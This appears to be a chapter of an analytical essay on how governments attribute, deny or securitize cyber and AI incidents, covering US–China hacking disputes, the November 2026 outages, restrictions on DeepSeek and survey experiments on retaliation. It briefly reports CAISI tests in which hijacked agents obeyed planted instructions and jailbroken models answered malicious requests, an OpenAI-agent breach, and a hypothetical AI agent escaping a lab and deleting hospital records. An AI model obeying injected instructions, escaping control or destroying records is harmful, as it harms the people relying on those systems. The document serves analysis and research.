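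On 25 September Obama and Xi announced an understanding that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", as SC Media's *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report* quotes it. The understanding covered theft from businesses but not political and military espionage, as Fortune's *China’s Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016) points out, so the personnel records fell outside it. Washington's restraint over those records may have helped to keep Xi's visit on track, but that is not enough to credit it with the understanding.

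The US government had spoken openly about business theft. In 2014 it charged Chinese officers with hacking companies such as U.S. Steel, and just before the summit it threatened sanctions on Chinese officials and companies. That threat explains the timing of Xi's promise better than the government's silence about a different theft does.

It is less clear whether the sanctions threat changed what Chinese hackers did. The security firm FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions by China-based groups in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). But FireEye's report, *Red Line Drawn*, dates the decline from the middle of 2014, over a year before the threat, so the charges of May 2014 fit the timing better. Kevin Mandia, a FireEye executive, credited public exposure, the charges and the sanctions threat together (Fortune,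 2016). The firm also gave weight to Xi's military and political reforms, according to Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low*.

Lawfare suggested that Washington had helped Xi more than it had coerced him, because he wanted to stop officials from using state resources for unauthorised hacking and American exposure showed him what they had been doing. FireEye's figures can't settle the matter because they cover only the networks that one company could see. Some of the fall in detected hacking may also reflect better concealment, since FireEye described the remaining hackers as fewer but more focused. A senior American official said in 2016 that the government was not yet ready to declare that China was fully complying.

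### Naming the hackers but not the state

A government can also name the attackers without naming a state, as Singapore did in July 2025. K. Shanmugam, its coordinating minister for national security, announced that a group called UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. He did not say which country, if any, was behind the group, and later explained that naming one was not in Singapore's interest at that time. But Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, had already publicly described UNC3886 as linked to China, so anyone who looked up the name could find the alleged connection.

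Naming the hacking group but not China gave Singapore many of the practical benefits of naming a state. Companies could look up the group's methods and search their own networks for them, and the hackers knew that Singapore had noticed. The government did not have to defend a claim about Beijing or explain how it would respond. China's embassy still objected to news reports that linked the group to China. The approach also depended on a private company having already made that link. If an AI agent carried out an attack that no company had traced, a government would have no existing group name to use.

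### A private hint and a shelved sanction

A government can publicly accuse a rival and still discuss the matter with it in private. The United States had already publicly blamed China for Volt Typhoon, a long campaign of intrusions into American infrastructure, when officials of the two countries met in Geneva in December 2024. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported the following April that Chinese officials at the meeting had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The sources described the remarks as indirect, but the American side took them as both an admission and a warning. China publicly denied involvement.

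If the report is accurate, China had reason to let American officials understand privately that it was behind the campaign while denying it in public. A warning over Taiwan works only if Washington knows who is giving it, but a public admission would have invited retaliation. American officials also learned something about the purpose of the intrusions that they could not have learned from network logs. Private exchanges like this need a line of communication that both sides trust, which is part of the case for the AI incident channel the two countries announced in September 2026.

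Washington also named China over Salt Typhoon, a campaign that penetrated American telephone companies, but the Financial Times reported in December 2025, again citing unnamed officials, that the administration had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security. The reported aim was to avoid upsetting the trade truce that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in October. The account is plausible because the truce mattered a great deal to both governments, but no official has confirmed that the sanctions were ready or that trade was the only reason for shelving them.

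The effect on deterrence is hard to estimate. China may have concluded that it could spy on American telephone networks without serious consequences. But sanctions might have deterred it no better than they seem to have deterred Russia after NotPetya. Losing the effect of these particular sanctions probably mattered less than making Washington's next threat less credible.

### When officials say there is nobody to blame

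In November 2026 the American government had to persuade people that no foreign state had caused a series of outages. On Thursday 12 November a Microsoft outage knocked out email around the world. On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide for almost five hours. Chase and United Airlines reported faults on Monday, and Apple and the NSA on Tuesday. On Wednesday Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that these were separate outages caused by maintenance and technical changes, and "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack", according to The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026).

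Officials explained the grounding of flights piecemeal. On the Friday afternoon Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, saw no sign of an attack but did not rule one out (Rediff's *No threat behind grounding of flights*, 2026). At a news conference that evening he said there was "zero evidence" of a cyber-attack (Rose, Kim and Chappell, *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos*, 2026). The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed old equipment but could not say why it had become overloaded on an ordinary day. By Monday Mullin was "98%" certain, and attributed one theory to "one guy that's very smart with tech", according to the Hindustan Times editorial *The Tech Panic and Government Credibility*. Some of this was honest uncertainty, but it sounded like evasion. Mint's *Cascade of outages triggers conspiracy theories—and finger-pointing* reports that even the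 president's political allies complained, and that videos with the hashtag "cyberattack" had more than 14 million views on TikTok within a week.

The technical account of the flight halt became fairly specific. The FAA found that its network had received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, overwhelming older equipment. It identified two possible sources, in Texas and Arkansas, and a contractor had been installing a router at the Arkansas site (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*). Microsoft blamed a software defect that had gone unnoticed since July.

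Some specialists still disagreed. Rodney Gullatte, whom companies hire to test their defences, told Jones (2026), in *This Is A Cyber Attack. All Day*, that this was "definitely" a cyber-attack. Stuart Madnick of MIT, who stressed that he had no inside information, said it might all be coincidence but called the coincidences "particularly peculiar". FOX 5 Atlanta's *FAA ground stop, bank outages spark concern despite White House denial* reported that Rajiv Garg, a professor at Emory University, thought it practically impossible for so many organisations to have the same trouble with patches in one week unless something connected them. He suspected careless use of AI or misinformation, not a foreign government.

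All three were arguing mainly from the clustering, which is good evidence against a string of unrelated accidents but poor evidence for an attack. Officials instead blamed a rush to install fixes on old systems, as AI tools found software flaws faster than before. Clayton later linked the NSA's outage to such emergency repairs, according to AND Magazine's *Part 1*. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* reported that Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was "fairly confident" the rush was the main cause, though another professor complained that nobody had fully explained anything. The rush would produce failures close together without any attacker. Since several incidents may have shared this cause, Secretary of State Marco Rubio's claim that they had nothing to do with one another is too strong. News coverage added to the apparent pattern by reporting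 glitches that would have gone unnoticed two weeks earlier.

The best reason to believe the denial is that a lie would have required many parties to take part, including Microsoft, Chase and the FAA's contractor. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also saw no sign of foreign interference, according to Hudson Valley Post's *New York Leaders Respond After Major Tech Outages Raise Fears*. He receives intelligence briefings and, as an opposition politician, had little reason to protect the administration.

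Many Americans were not convinced. The headline of Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* says that 46% thought the glitches were no coincidence. Conservative HQ's *Are Tech Outages Just Glitches, Or Part Of A Plan?* describes the same 46% as believing in a coordinated cyber-attack, but a person who blames hurried repairs would also think the failures were no coincidence. The Straits Times' *Tech paranoia intensifies in US after outages roil public trust* reports that shoppers stocked up on food, water and batteries, and that most of Costco's expensive generators sold out online.

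Rubio promised that the government would report any threat whose cause it had identified, because it had "a duty" to do so (Townhall's *Secretary of State Marco Rubio Pushes Back on Fears* (2026)). Governments do not always do this, and a denial is less convincing from a government that people expect to hide attacks. Suppose a listener thinks an attack and an innocent fault are equally likely, and that the government would always deny an attack after an innocent fault. If she thinks it would also deny one real attack in ten, its denial lowers her suspicion from 50% to about 9%. If she thinks it would deny six real attacks in ten, her suspicion falls only to about 38%.

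In 2015 the government admitted the theft and withheld only the culprit's name, so that case gives limited support to the more suspicious listener. General distrust probably mattered more. In a poll published two months before the outages, about six in ten American adults had little or no trust in federal information about foreign affairs (Thomson-DeVeaux and Sanders, 2026, *Mistrust of US government information is rising across major issues*).

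Openness about earlier attacks can also make a later denial harder to believe. Officials had blamed Iran for attacks on water systems and supermarket refrigeration earlier in 2026, so another foreign attack was easy to imagine. On the day the flights stopped, the FBI warned about hackers using the AI attack tool ARTEX, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*. The warning was useful to companies defending their networks, but it gave anxious travellers another reason to doubt the story about the router.

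## How does an incident become a national security threat?

Officials who deny an attack, as American officials did in November 2026, want to calm the public. Governments more often try to persuade people that a problem threatens the nation and calls for unusual measures, a process political scientists call securitization. A harmful incident can help them do this but isn't necessary. In early 2025, several governments restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese AI system, as a security risk before anyone had publicly traced an attack or a serious injury to it.

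### How a problem becomes a matter of survival

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the Danish political scientist Wæver called the word "security" a speech act, meaning that saying it performs an action, as making a promise or a bet does. Most scholars had treated security as a condition that a country could have more or less of. Wæver argued that an official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. He saw that leaders could abuse this right and thought such abuse hard to prevent, because he defined a security problem as whatever elites declare to be one.

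Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a method in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main text of the Copenhagen School. They kept the traditional view that security concerns survival, but applied it to the environment, the economy, society and politics as well as the military (Critical Legal Thinking, *Key Concept*, 2025).

A researcher using securitization theory looks for a speaker, usually someone with authority, who claims that something valuable is in mortal danger. This is often the state, but it can be something else, such as national identity. E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*, for instance, criticises the portrayal of migrants as a threat to national identity. The researcher then asks whether an audience accepts the claim and goes along with a measure that would normally be unacceptable.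 *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) quotes the theory's 1998 test, which is whether the argument makes "an audience tolerate violations of rules that would otherwise have to be obeyed". Until that happens, the speaker has only made what the theory calls a securitizing move.

While engineers are patching a flaw in an AI tool that hospitals use, hardly anyone outside the industry notices. The flaw becomes a political issue if newspapers report it and members of parliament argue over who should pay. It becomes a security issue if a minister says it could cripple the country and orders every hospital to disconnect the tool overnight, without the usual consultation, and people accept this.

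### The restrictions on DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Within a week its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Under its privacy policy, the company kept users' data in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and governments reacted within days.

| Government | Who spoke | What they said was at risk | What they did |
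|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | The data protection authority | Users' personal data | Ordered DeepSeek on 30 January to stop processing Italians' data |
| Taiwan | The digital ministry | National information security | Told government agencies and critical infrastructure on 31 January not to use it |
| Texas | The governor | The state's critical infrastructure | Banned it from government devices on 31 January |
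| Australia | The home affairs department | Government systems and data | Ordered its removal from government devices on 4 February |
| South Korea | Several ministries, then the privacy regulator | Official information, then users' personal data | Blocked it on ministry computers, then had new downloads suspended from 15 February |

The security argument was that if DeepSeek held the data and the law compelled it to cooperate, Chinese intelligence could read whatever a foreign official typed. None of these governments published evidence that this had happened. The nearest thing to an incident came on 29 January, when the security firm Wiz reported that DeepSeek had left a database of chat histories and secret keys open to the internet. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. The lapse was serious, but it exposed the data to everybody and was not evidence of the Chinese state's intentions.

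China's foreign ministry replied that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and accused other governments of stretching the concept of national security too far. Wæver might have found the complaint familiar, though China had an obvious interest in making it.

Most of the restrictions hardly count as exceptional by the standard of the 1998 book. Governments routinely decide what software their staff may install, and Australia had already removed TikTok from official devices in 2023. Australians could still use DeepSeek at home. A bill that the American senator Josh Hawley introduced that January came closer, since it would have made trade in AI technology with China punishable by long prison sentences, but Congress did not pass it that year. Officials had persuaded their own civil services, and perhaps much of the public, that DeepSeek was risky, but they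 had not asked anyone to accept the breaking of a rule.

The South Korean case shows why it matters which agency acts. The privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had been passing what users typed, without their consent, to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Because the breach was specific, DeepSeek could fix it by changing its practices and privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April. If a ban instead rests on the law of a company's home country, the company cannot fix the problem, because it cannot change that law.

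### What the American government measured

On 30 September 2025, eight months after the first restrictions, the American government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of DeepSeek's models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

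CAISI tested how easily outsiders could divert AI agents from their tasks by planting malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents built on the leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, which words requests so that a model stops refusing them, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

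These are large differences, but they point to an unsafe product more than a hostile state. Anyone can hijack a badly defended agent, including a thief with no link to Beijing, and the victim is whoever chose to use it. The weakness remains wherever the model runs, whereas users can avoid Chinese servers by running DeepSeek's published weights on a computer that sends nothing to China. None of NIST's listed key findings concerns where users' data goes, which was the main reason governments had given for acting in January and February.

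CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, a finding more relevant to national security. NIST's summary gives only this ratio, so readers cannot tell how often a user would encounter such a claim.

Lutnick's conclusion also went well beyond what the tests could support. DeepSeek was the only foreign developer among the models compared, so the results cannot show whether its faults are typical of Chinese models, let alone of all foreign ones. He also treated poor performance as a danger, which it is for a company that buys the product but less so for a country that fears an attack. The performance gap was largest in software engineering and hacking tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more than DeepSeek's best. An attacker in 2025 would have found the American model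 more capable, although DeepSeek's was more likely to comply with an attacker's requests.

### Audience, context and real danger

Later scholars have complained that the Copenhagen School focuses too much on the speaker. Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that a speaker's success depends heavily on the audience and the circumstances, and that the speaker "has to tune his/her language to the audience's experience" (quoted in Hansen and Nissenbaum). Restrictions on the DeepSeek app partly support his view. Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, and Italy restricted the app within about a day of each other, and Taiwan's officials cited national security while Italy's cited personal data. But Italy's data protection authority can act only on personal data, so its wording may reflect its legal powers more than the concerns of Italians.

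Officials also adjust their language to suit their purposes. In June 2025, when Lutnick renamed the American AI Safety Institute as CAISI, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He was referring to rules for American companies, and less than four months later he invoked national security himself against a Chinese company. In Europe, privacy regulators led much of the response to DeepSeek. Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful content in June 2025, though the Czech government barred it from state administration on security grounds the following month.

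China's leaders also describe AI as a security matter, largely for a domestic audience. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Jinghan Zeng (2021) argued that the central government does this to mobilise local officials, companies and the public. In his account the aim is to speed up AI development, whereas the bans on DeepSeek were meant to keep a technology out. Zeng thought the approach might undermine China's own goals for AI. It could do so because foreign governments hear the speeches too.

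Hansen and Nissenbaum made a different revision, arguing that cyber security should count as a separate sector with its own ways of making a threat convincing. The 1998 book had considered the Pentagon's warnings about hacking and set them aside, saying hacking had "no cascading effects on other security issues". By 2009 that looked wrong. President Clinton had set up a commission on critical infrastructure, President Bush had issued a cyberspace strategy, and NATO had backed a cyber defence centre in Estonia after large digital attacks there in 2007.

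Hansen and Nissenbaum describe three ways that officials present cyber problems as security threats. The first, hypersecuritization, is to warn that a damaged network could bring down banks, power and defence in quick succession. No such disaster had occurred when they wrote, so officials turned to history and warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Sceptics could cite the lack of a disaster as a sign of exaggeration, while believers could reply that it didn't prove one would never happen. NotPetya has since provided a partial example. Officials also appeal to everyday experience, such as card fraud, and tell ordinary users that their carelessness endangers everyone. Finally, they present some questions as ones that only experts can settle, which Hansen and Nissenbaum call technification because it makes a political choice look neutral. CAISI's tests could have this effect even if they are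 sound, since Lutnick linked their results to the phrase "adversary AI", which no benchmark can test.

A more basic objection is that the theory cannot distinguish a false alarm from a justified one. Knudsen (2001), in *Post-Copenhagen Security Studies*, accepted that securitization is useful for studying how governments make policy, but objected to the implication that it does not matter whether states really face danger. Politicians do imagine things, he wrote, but large numbers of them rarely imagine the same thing at once. Two years later the American and British governments invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that did not exist, so shared error is more common than he allowed. His main point still holds, because someone studying DeepSeek with the 1998 method can explain why audiences accepted officials' warnings, but needs other evidence, such as the South Korean regulator's findings,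 to learn whether the officials were right.

Knudsen also found the term "securitization" ambiguous. It can mean taking an issue out of ordinary debate or bringing a neglected issue into debate for the first time. When Finland declared the military side of its northern policy off limits, observers disagreed about whether this was securitization or the reverse.

### Crime, unsafe product, accident or hostile act

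Security is only one way to classify a harm. Hansen and Nissenbaum contrast treating cyber problems as security threats with treating them as political, economic, criminal or purely technical problems. In practice, an AI harm is usually described in one of four ways, each of which puts different officials in charge.

| Description | Who leads | What they need to establish | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
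| Crime | Police and the justice ministry | Who did it, and with what intent | Arrest, trial, extradition |
| Unsafe product | A consumer, market or data regulator | That the product is dangerous or breaks the rules | Fines, withdrawal, a corrected version |
| Accident | A technical agency or independent investigators | What went wrong | Published findings and new standards |
| Hostile act | Intelligence agencies and the foreign and defence ministries | Which state was behind it | Accusation, sanctions, countermeasures |

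Suppose a foreign AI agent wipes a hospital's appointment records. The police will look for a person responsible and close the case if they find none. A regulator can act without finding a culprit, because it only has to show that the agent lacked a safeguard. Accident investigators will want every log, and will want to publish what they learn so that other hospitals can check their own systems. An intelligence agency will want the same logs but may classify them to protect its sources. A government that starts by treating the failure as a hostile act can therefore make a simple fault harder to discover. But if the government treats an attack as a fault, technicians may restore the system on the first morning and erase the only traces of the intruder.

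Governments can describe an incident in more than one way at a time. After NotPetya, the United States imposed sanctions and also brought ordinary criminal charges. The description can also change as facts emerge. The Hugging Face breach looked like a crime until OpenAI recognised its own agents. Such changes are harder for officials who have already made a public accusation. A regulator who learns that a foreign army was responsible can hand over the file without embarrassment, but a prime minister who has accused that army on television has to retract the accusation publicly if the cause turns out to be a software fault.

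### Returning an issue to ordinary politics

The Copenhagen School calls the reverse of securitization desecuritization. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (Hansen 2012) quotes the 1998 definition, "the shifting of issues out of emergency mode" and back into normal political bargaining. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde preferred desecuritization in the long run because emergencies leave little room for debate.

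Desecuritizing an issue on purpose is hard. Hansen points out that nobody can do it by announcing that the issue is no longer a threat, because the announcement itself uses the language of threats. Jay Clayton's denial that the November outages were an attack had this problem, however much people trusted him. Desecuritization usually happens through other dealings, and Hansen finds four forms of it in the studies that apply the concept.

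Sometimes governments describe an issue in other terms while the larger conflict goes on. The treaties after Chernobyl did this by treating nuclear accidents as a matter of notification and measurement while both sides kept their missiles. In other cases, a new threat replaces the old one, so governments go on thinking in terms of threats, with a different enemy. In a third form, which Hansen calls rearticulation, the parties resolve the danger that caused the alarm, and the issue returns to open debate. South Korea's dealings with DeepSeek over the downloads came close to this, although the danger there was to privacy.

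Hansen's remaining form is silencing, in which an issue leaves the security agenda and the people it affects are no longer heard. Her example is a study of Sierra Leone after its civil war, where female former fighters did not get the money and attention that the men received. Patients could suffer something similar if a government anxious to protect trade talks called the wiped hospital records a technical fault and closed the matter. This would end the quarrel with the other state, but nobody would have found out why the agent wiped the records or whether it could happen at another hospital.

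## What do experiments show about public blame and retaliation?

In securitization theory, an official's warning succeeds only if an audience accepts it. Researchers use survey experiments to test what makes an audience accept a warning. They write several versions of an invented attack, identical except for a detail or two, such as the suspect's country or the number of dead. Each respondent sees one version chosen at random, so a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the details that changed. The experiments closest to AI incidents concern cyber-attacks.

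### Deaths, damage and the method of attack

Public pressure on a government to retaliate may depend on the weapon used as well as the harm done. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) reports that Jacquelyn Schneider and Sarah Kreps (2019) found the public less willing to retaliate after a cyber-attack than after a physical attack with the same effects. Their study apparently used a design that Schneider, a political scientist, had set out in slides published in 2018 by NSI, an American research firm. Members of the American public would read one of nine scenarios about an attack on a power plant. The scenarios varied both the weapon (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the effects, so they included a nuclear strike that did only economic damage.

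Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, replaced written scenarios with fake television news. In October 2018 they surveyed 1,848 people (607 in the United States, 597 in Britain and 644 in Israel). Some watched a bulletin in which a cyber-attack derailed a train and killed seven passengers. Others watched one in which a cyber-attack on a railway led to the theft of tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Two more versions described the same outcomes but blamed conventional terrorism, and a control group saw no bulletin. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, their support for cyber or missile strikes on the attacker's military and civilian targets.

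Support was about 0.4 points lower among people who saw the cyber theft than among people who saw the deadly conventional attack. Each step to the right on a seven-point scale of political views went with 0.2 to 0.3 points more support, so this modest gap equals one to two steps. When the cyber-attack killed people, support was as high as after the deadly conventional attack. Most of this pattern came from the British and Israeli respondents, and the American sample showed no detectable difference between the versions.

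Surprisingly, people in the control group, who had seen no bulletin, supported retaliation as strongly as those who had watched bulletins about deadly attacks. Shandler and his co-authors suspected that respondents given no details had imagined something terrible, and a follow-up with 737 new respondents supported this. A government that announces an attack but gives few details may therefore lead the public to imagine many deaths.

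The same result also weakens the study's claim that anger turns news of an attack into support for retaliation. The researchers estimated that anger raised support by about a tenth of a point compared with the control group, but that group is a poor baseline if its members were already picturing a massacre. The researchers also randomly assigned the bulletins but not the anger, so another factor could have made the same people both angry and vengeful. They calculated that this factor would have to be implausibly large to explain away their result.

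Results from other experiments differ on how much the damage matters. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans preferred to answer a cyber-attack in kind, but supported going further as economic damage and deaths increased. They also wanted harsher retaliation when a state agency or terrorist group was responsible than when the attackers had no such affiliation. Hedgecock and Sukin varied the method of attack, its effects, the time it took to discover and the certainty about the culprit, and found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack.

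The format of the surveys may explain some of this. Leal and Musgrave ran a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a case at once and usually has each respondent judge several cases. Someone who reads about a single attack on their country may want retaliation simply because it was an attack. Someone who also reads about an attack that killed twenty people is more likely to notice that the first killed nobody. This explanation fits the American viewers in Shandler's study, who each saw one bulletin and responded much like Hedgecock and Sukin's respondents. It doesn't fit the British and Israeli viewers, who also saw only one bulletin but did distinguish between attacks. Testing it would require using both formats with the same population.

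### How sure people want to be, and of whom

Hedgecock and Sukin found that the covertness of an attack mattered most. Support for retaliation fell when the victim took a long time to discover the attack or was unsure who had done it, whether the attack was physical or cyber. People may associate cyber-attacks with slow and doubtful attribution, which may partly explain the restraint that Kreps and Schneider had found.

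Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, tried to find how certain people need to be about who was responsible for an attack before they support retaliation. They gave 2,025 Americans pairs of scenarios and asked which course they preferred. Georgia Tech's article about the study, *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), describes a typical pair in which intelligence sources are 70% certain that China attacked the United States in one scenario and 40% certain that Britain did in the other. The scenarios also varied the proposed retaliation and the chance that the conflict would escalate. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much weight people give to each feature.

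Support for retaliation rose with certainty about who was responsible, and the researchers estimated that the public would back it once certainty reached about 60%. American intelligence analysts can use "likely" for a probability as low as 55%, so a government that says a rival was "likely" responsible could mean a probability above or below that threshold.

Respondents also leaned more towards retaliation at 50% certainty if the suspect was China than if it was England, according to Georgia Tech. Republicans distinguished more sharply between allies and rivals than Democrats did. Treating the two countries differently looks like the mistake in the earlier example of the deleted hospital records, where officials counted their suspicion of a rival twice. The intelligence agencies' 50% should already reflect what they know about China's habits, so it should mean the same for both countries.

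But there are other explanations. Some respondents may have adjusted the agencies' figure to fit their own suspicions, which might be reasonable if they think agencies are too cautious about China. Others may have accepted the figure and judged that mistakenly hitting an ally would be worse than mistakenly hitting a rival. Some may simply have wanted to punish China for other things. The choices that Jardine and his co-authors recorded are consistent with all of these explanations, because the scenario gave respondents the probability and they chose how to respond.

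Uncertainty seems to matter most for the harshest measures. In an earlier experiment of the same type, Jardine and Porter (*Pick Your Poison*, 2020) found that doubt about the attacker reduced support for more severe retaliation. They concluded that the difficulty of attribution makes deterrence harder but helps keep conflicts from escalating. A government with weak evidence may therefore find support for expelling diplomats but not for missile strikes.

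Public support for retaliation also depends on who backs the accusation. In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das studied when Americans would support using force after a cyber-attack. According to Shandler and colleagues, Kreps and Das concluded that agreement between the two main parties on who was responsible can offset some of the reluctance that uncertainty causes. An accusation made by a president alone would presumably offset less of it, however good the intelligence.

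### Attacks through a proxy

States often act through other groups and can then deny giving the orders. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) tested how this affects retaliation in an experiment with 735 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet read about an attack in Somalia, launched from across the border, that caused casualties among American soldiers (four) and Somali civilians (eight). The story varied the attackers, who were the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no stated sponsor, and whether they used a cyber-attack or weapons. The cadets then chose one response from a list that ran from doing nothing, through denunciation and sanctions, to physical attacks on a state.

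Using a proxy gave Iran considerable protection. Among cadets who read that Iran's army had carried out the attack, 27% wanted a physical strike on Iran. Among those who read that an Iranian-sponsored group had done it, only 7% did, although 71% thought the group had strong ties to Iran. They preferred to hit the group instead.

The 245 cadets who read about insurgents with no stated sponsor had to guess whether a state was behind them, and 141 thought one was. Of these, 44 named Iran, 29 China and 20 Russia, so about two-thirds named one of three American rivals, though the scenario gave no evidence against any state. The survey had asked about Iran beforehand, which may have put that country in their minds. But only 8% wanted to retaliate against the state they suspected, while 72% wanted to retaliate against the insurgents.

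Sukin and Hedgecock's main claim is that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but milder. They counted a response as escalation if it crossed a threshold, for example by answering a cyber-attack with physical force or a proxy's attack with a strike on its sponsor. By this measure, 41% of cadets escalated after a cyber-attack, compared with 5% after an armed one. The comparison is lopsided because the list of possible responses included many ways to go beyond a cyber-attack but few ways to go beyond an armed one. Sukin and Hedgecock therefore compared the cadets' choices with the results expected from random picking. The table shows this comparison for attacks by the Iranian-sponsored group.

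| Attack by the Iranian-sponsored group | Milder response | Matching response | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, cadets' choices | 16% | 30% | 54% |
| Cyber, random choices | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Armed, cadets' choices | 43% | 48% | 9% |
| Armed, random choices | 57% | 14% | 29% |

Cadets escalated more often than chance after the cyber-attack and less often after the armed one, so the list does not account for the whole difference. But comparing their choices with random picking is a weak test of whether deniability mattered. A cadet who would bomb the insurgents whatever they had done would count as escalating after a cyber-attack and as matching after an armed one, even if he never considered deniability. Some cadets did adjust to the method, since the most common reply to either kind of attack was the same kind of attack on the insurgents. But about a third answered cyber-attacks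 with physical force, and some of them may have preferred force regardless of the method.

The result also appears to contradict the same two researchers' 2023 finding that covertness reduces support for retaliation, but the two experiments measured different things. The earlier one varied how sure the victim was of the attacker's identity and how long discovery took, and measured support for retaliation. The later one usually identified the attacker, and compared the severity of the response with that of the attack. A mild response to a very mild attack can count as escalation and still be much less than people would demand after an open assault.

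### From opinion to policy

All these respondents judged hypothetical events that had no consequences for them. The survey did not include counter-retaliation, objections from allies, or denials with supporting documents from the accused government. The scenarios also gave respondents information that the public seldom has. Governments rarely publish their certainty as a percentage, and many Americans distrust federal information about foreign affairs.

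Shandler and his co-authors measured support for retaliation immediately after people watched a frightening bulletin, whereas governments may take months to accuse anyone, as they did after NotPetya. If delay reduces support for retaliation, as Hedgecock and Sukin found, anger recorded within minutes is a poor guide to what voters will want once investigators have finished. It is a better guide to the first days, when the public may be reacting to a story that turns out to be wrong. Georgia Tech cites Shandler's example of an employee's mistake at a Florida water plant, which news reports described as a major cyber-attack.

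Most of the samples are American, and some are unusual even for the United States. Cadets learn about escalation in class and are more hawkish than civilians, according to research that Sukin and Hedgecock cite. Sukin and Hedgecock defend using cadets because junior officers in the field are likely to help decide how to answer an attack of this size. That is reasonable for a skirmish in Somalia but less so for sanctions on Iran. The three-country study covers the United States and two close American partners, selected for their similar exposure to terrorism. Its results may not apply to India or Brazil, let alone to China, where an American laboratory would be the foreign suspect.

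Players in a simulation face consequences a little more directly than survey respondents do, because another player can respond. Sukin and Hedgecock describe a wargame at the Naval War College in which officers used cyber operations cautiously because they feared retaliation. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a game with 580 players to study how emerging technologies affect nuclear crises. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes a smaller project that combined a simulation with a survey of 800 people recruited online. About 52% of the survey respondents chose to de-escalate, 30% preferred minor diplomatic or economic steps and 18% chose a more escalatory response. The simulation's players showed similar restraint, which is some reassurance about surveys, although the stakes in a game aren't real either.

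Public opinion could restrain a government as well as push it to retaliate. Marks (2019), in *The Cybersecurity 202*, a Washington Post newsletter, reported research suggesting that the American public might press leaders to keep a cyber conflict under control. He also quoted Schneider as saying that researchers were converging on the idea that cyber-attacks "aren't unusually escalatory". Opinion probably matters most for bombing, which is visible and can cause deaths at home, but it had no obvious role in the reported decision to drop sanctions on China over Salt Typhoon.

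### The experiment that AI incidents need

None of the experiments above involved an AI system, and all of them described attacks. Respondents might be unsure who had attacked, but they never had to consider whether the harm was an accident. The experiments therefore leave out the difficult cases, such as an AI agent that escapes from a foreign laboratory and breaks into computer systems as a hacker would. The cadets' list also had no cooperative options, such as a joint investigation or common safety rules, so that experiment could not show when people prefer cooperation to retaliation.

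Laufer, Gillespie and Silvera (2009) studied how a product's country of manufacture affects whom consumers blame when the cause of harm is unclear. An AI accident raises a similar question, since the fault could lie with the developer, the operator or a hospital that installed the system badly. But a shopper who blames a foreign manufacturer can buy another brand, whereas a voter who blames a foreign government may want sanctions. We therefore can't infer from consumer studies how far voters would go.

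An experiment on AI would need to vary nationality, intent and certainty separately. Respondents could read that an AI agent broke into a hospital's booking system and deleted its records, forcing it to cancel 300 operations, though nobody died. They would learn that investigators were 40, 60 or 80% sure that the agent came from a particular laboratory in China, in Britain or in the respondent's own country. They would also learn what the agent's logs showed: an order to damage the hospital, a decision by its operators to ignore warnings that it might escape, or an escape despite sensible precautions. Investigators can have logs like these without knowing whose agent it was. Each respondent would read one of the 27 possible versions.

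Respondents would then choose as many responses as they liked from a list that included sanctions, a public accusation, private talks, a joint investigation and new safety rules for every country. They could choose several because governments often combine responses, as they did after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner. Before choosing, a random half of respondents would estimate how likely it was that the laboratory was responsible and that it had meant harm. The other half would skip those questions, in case answering them changed what people wanted to do.

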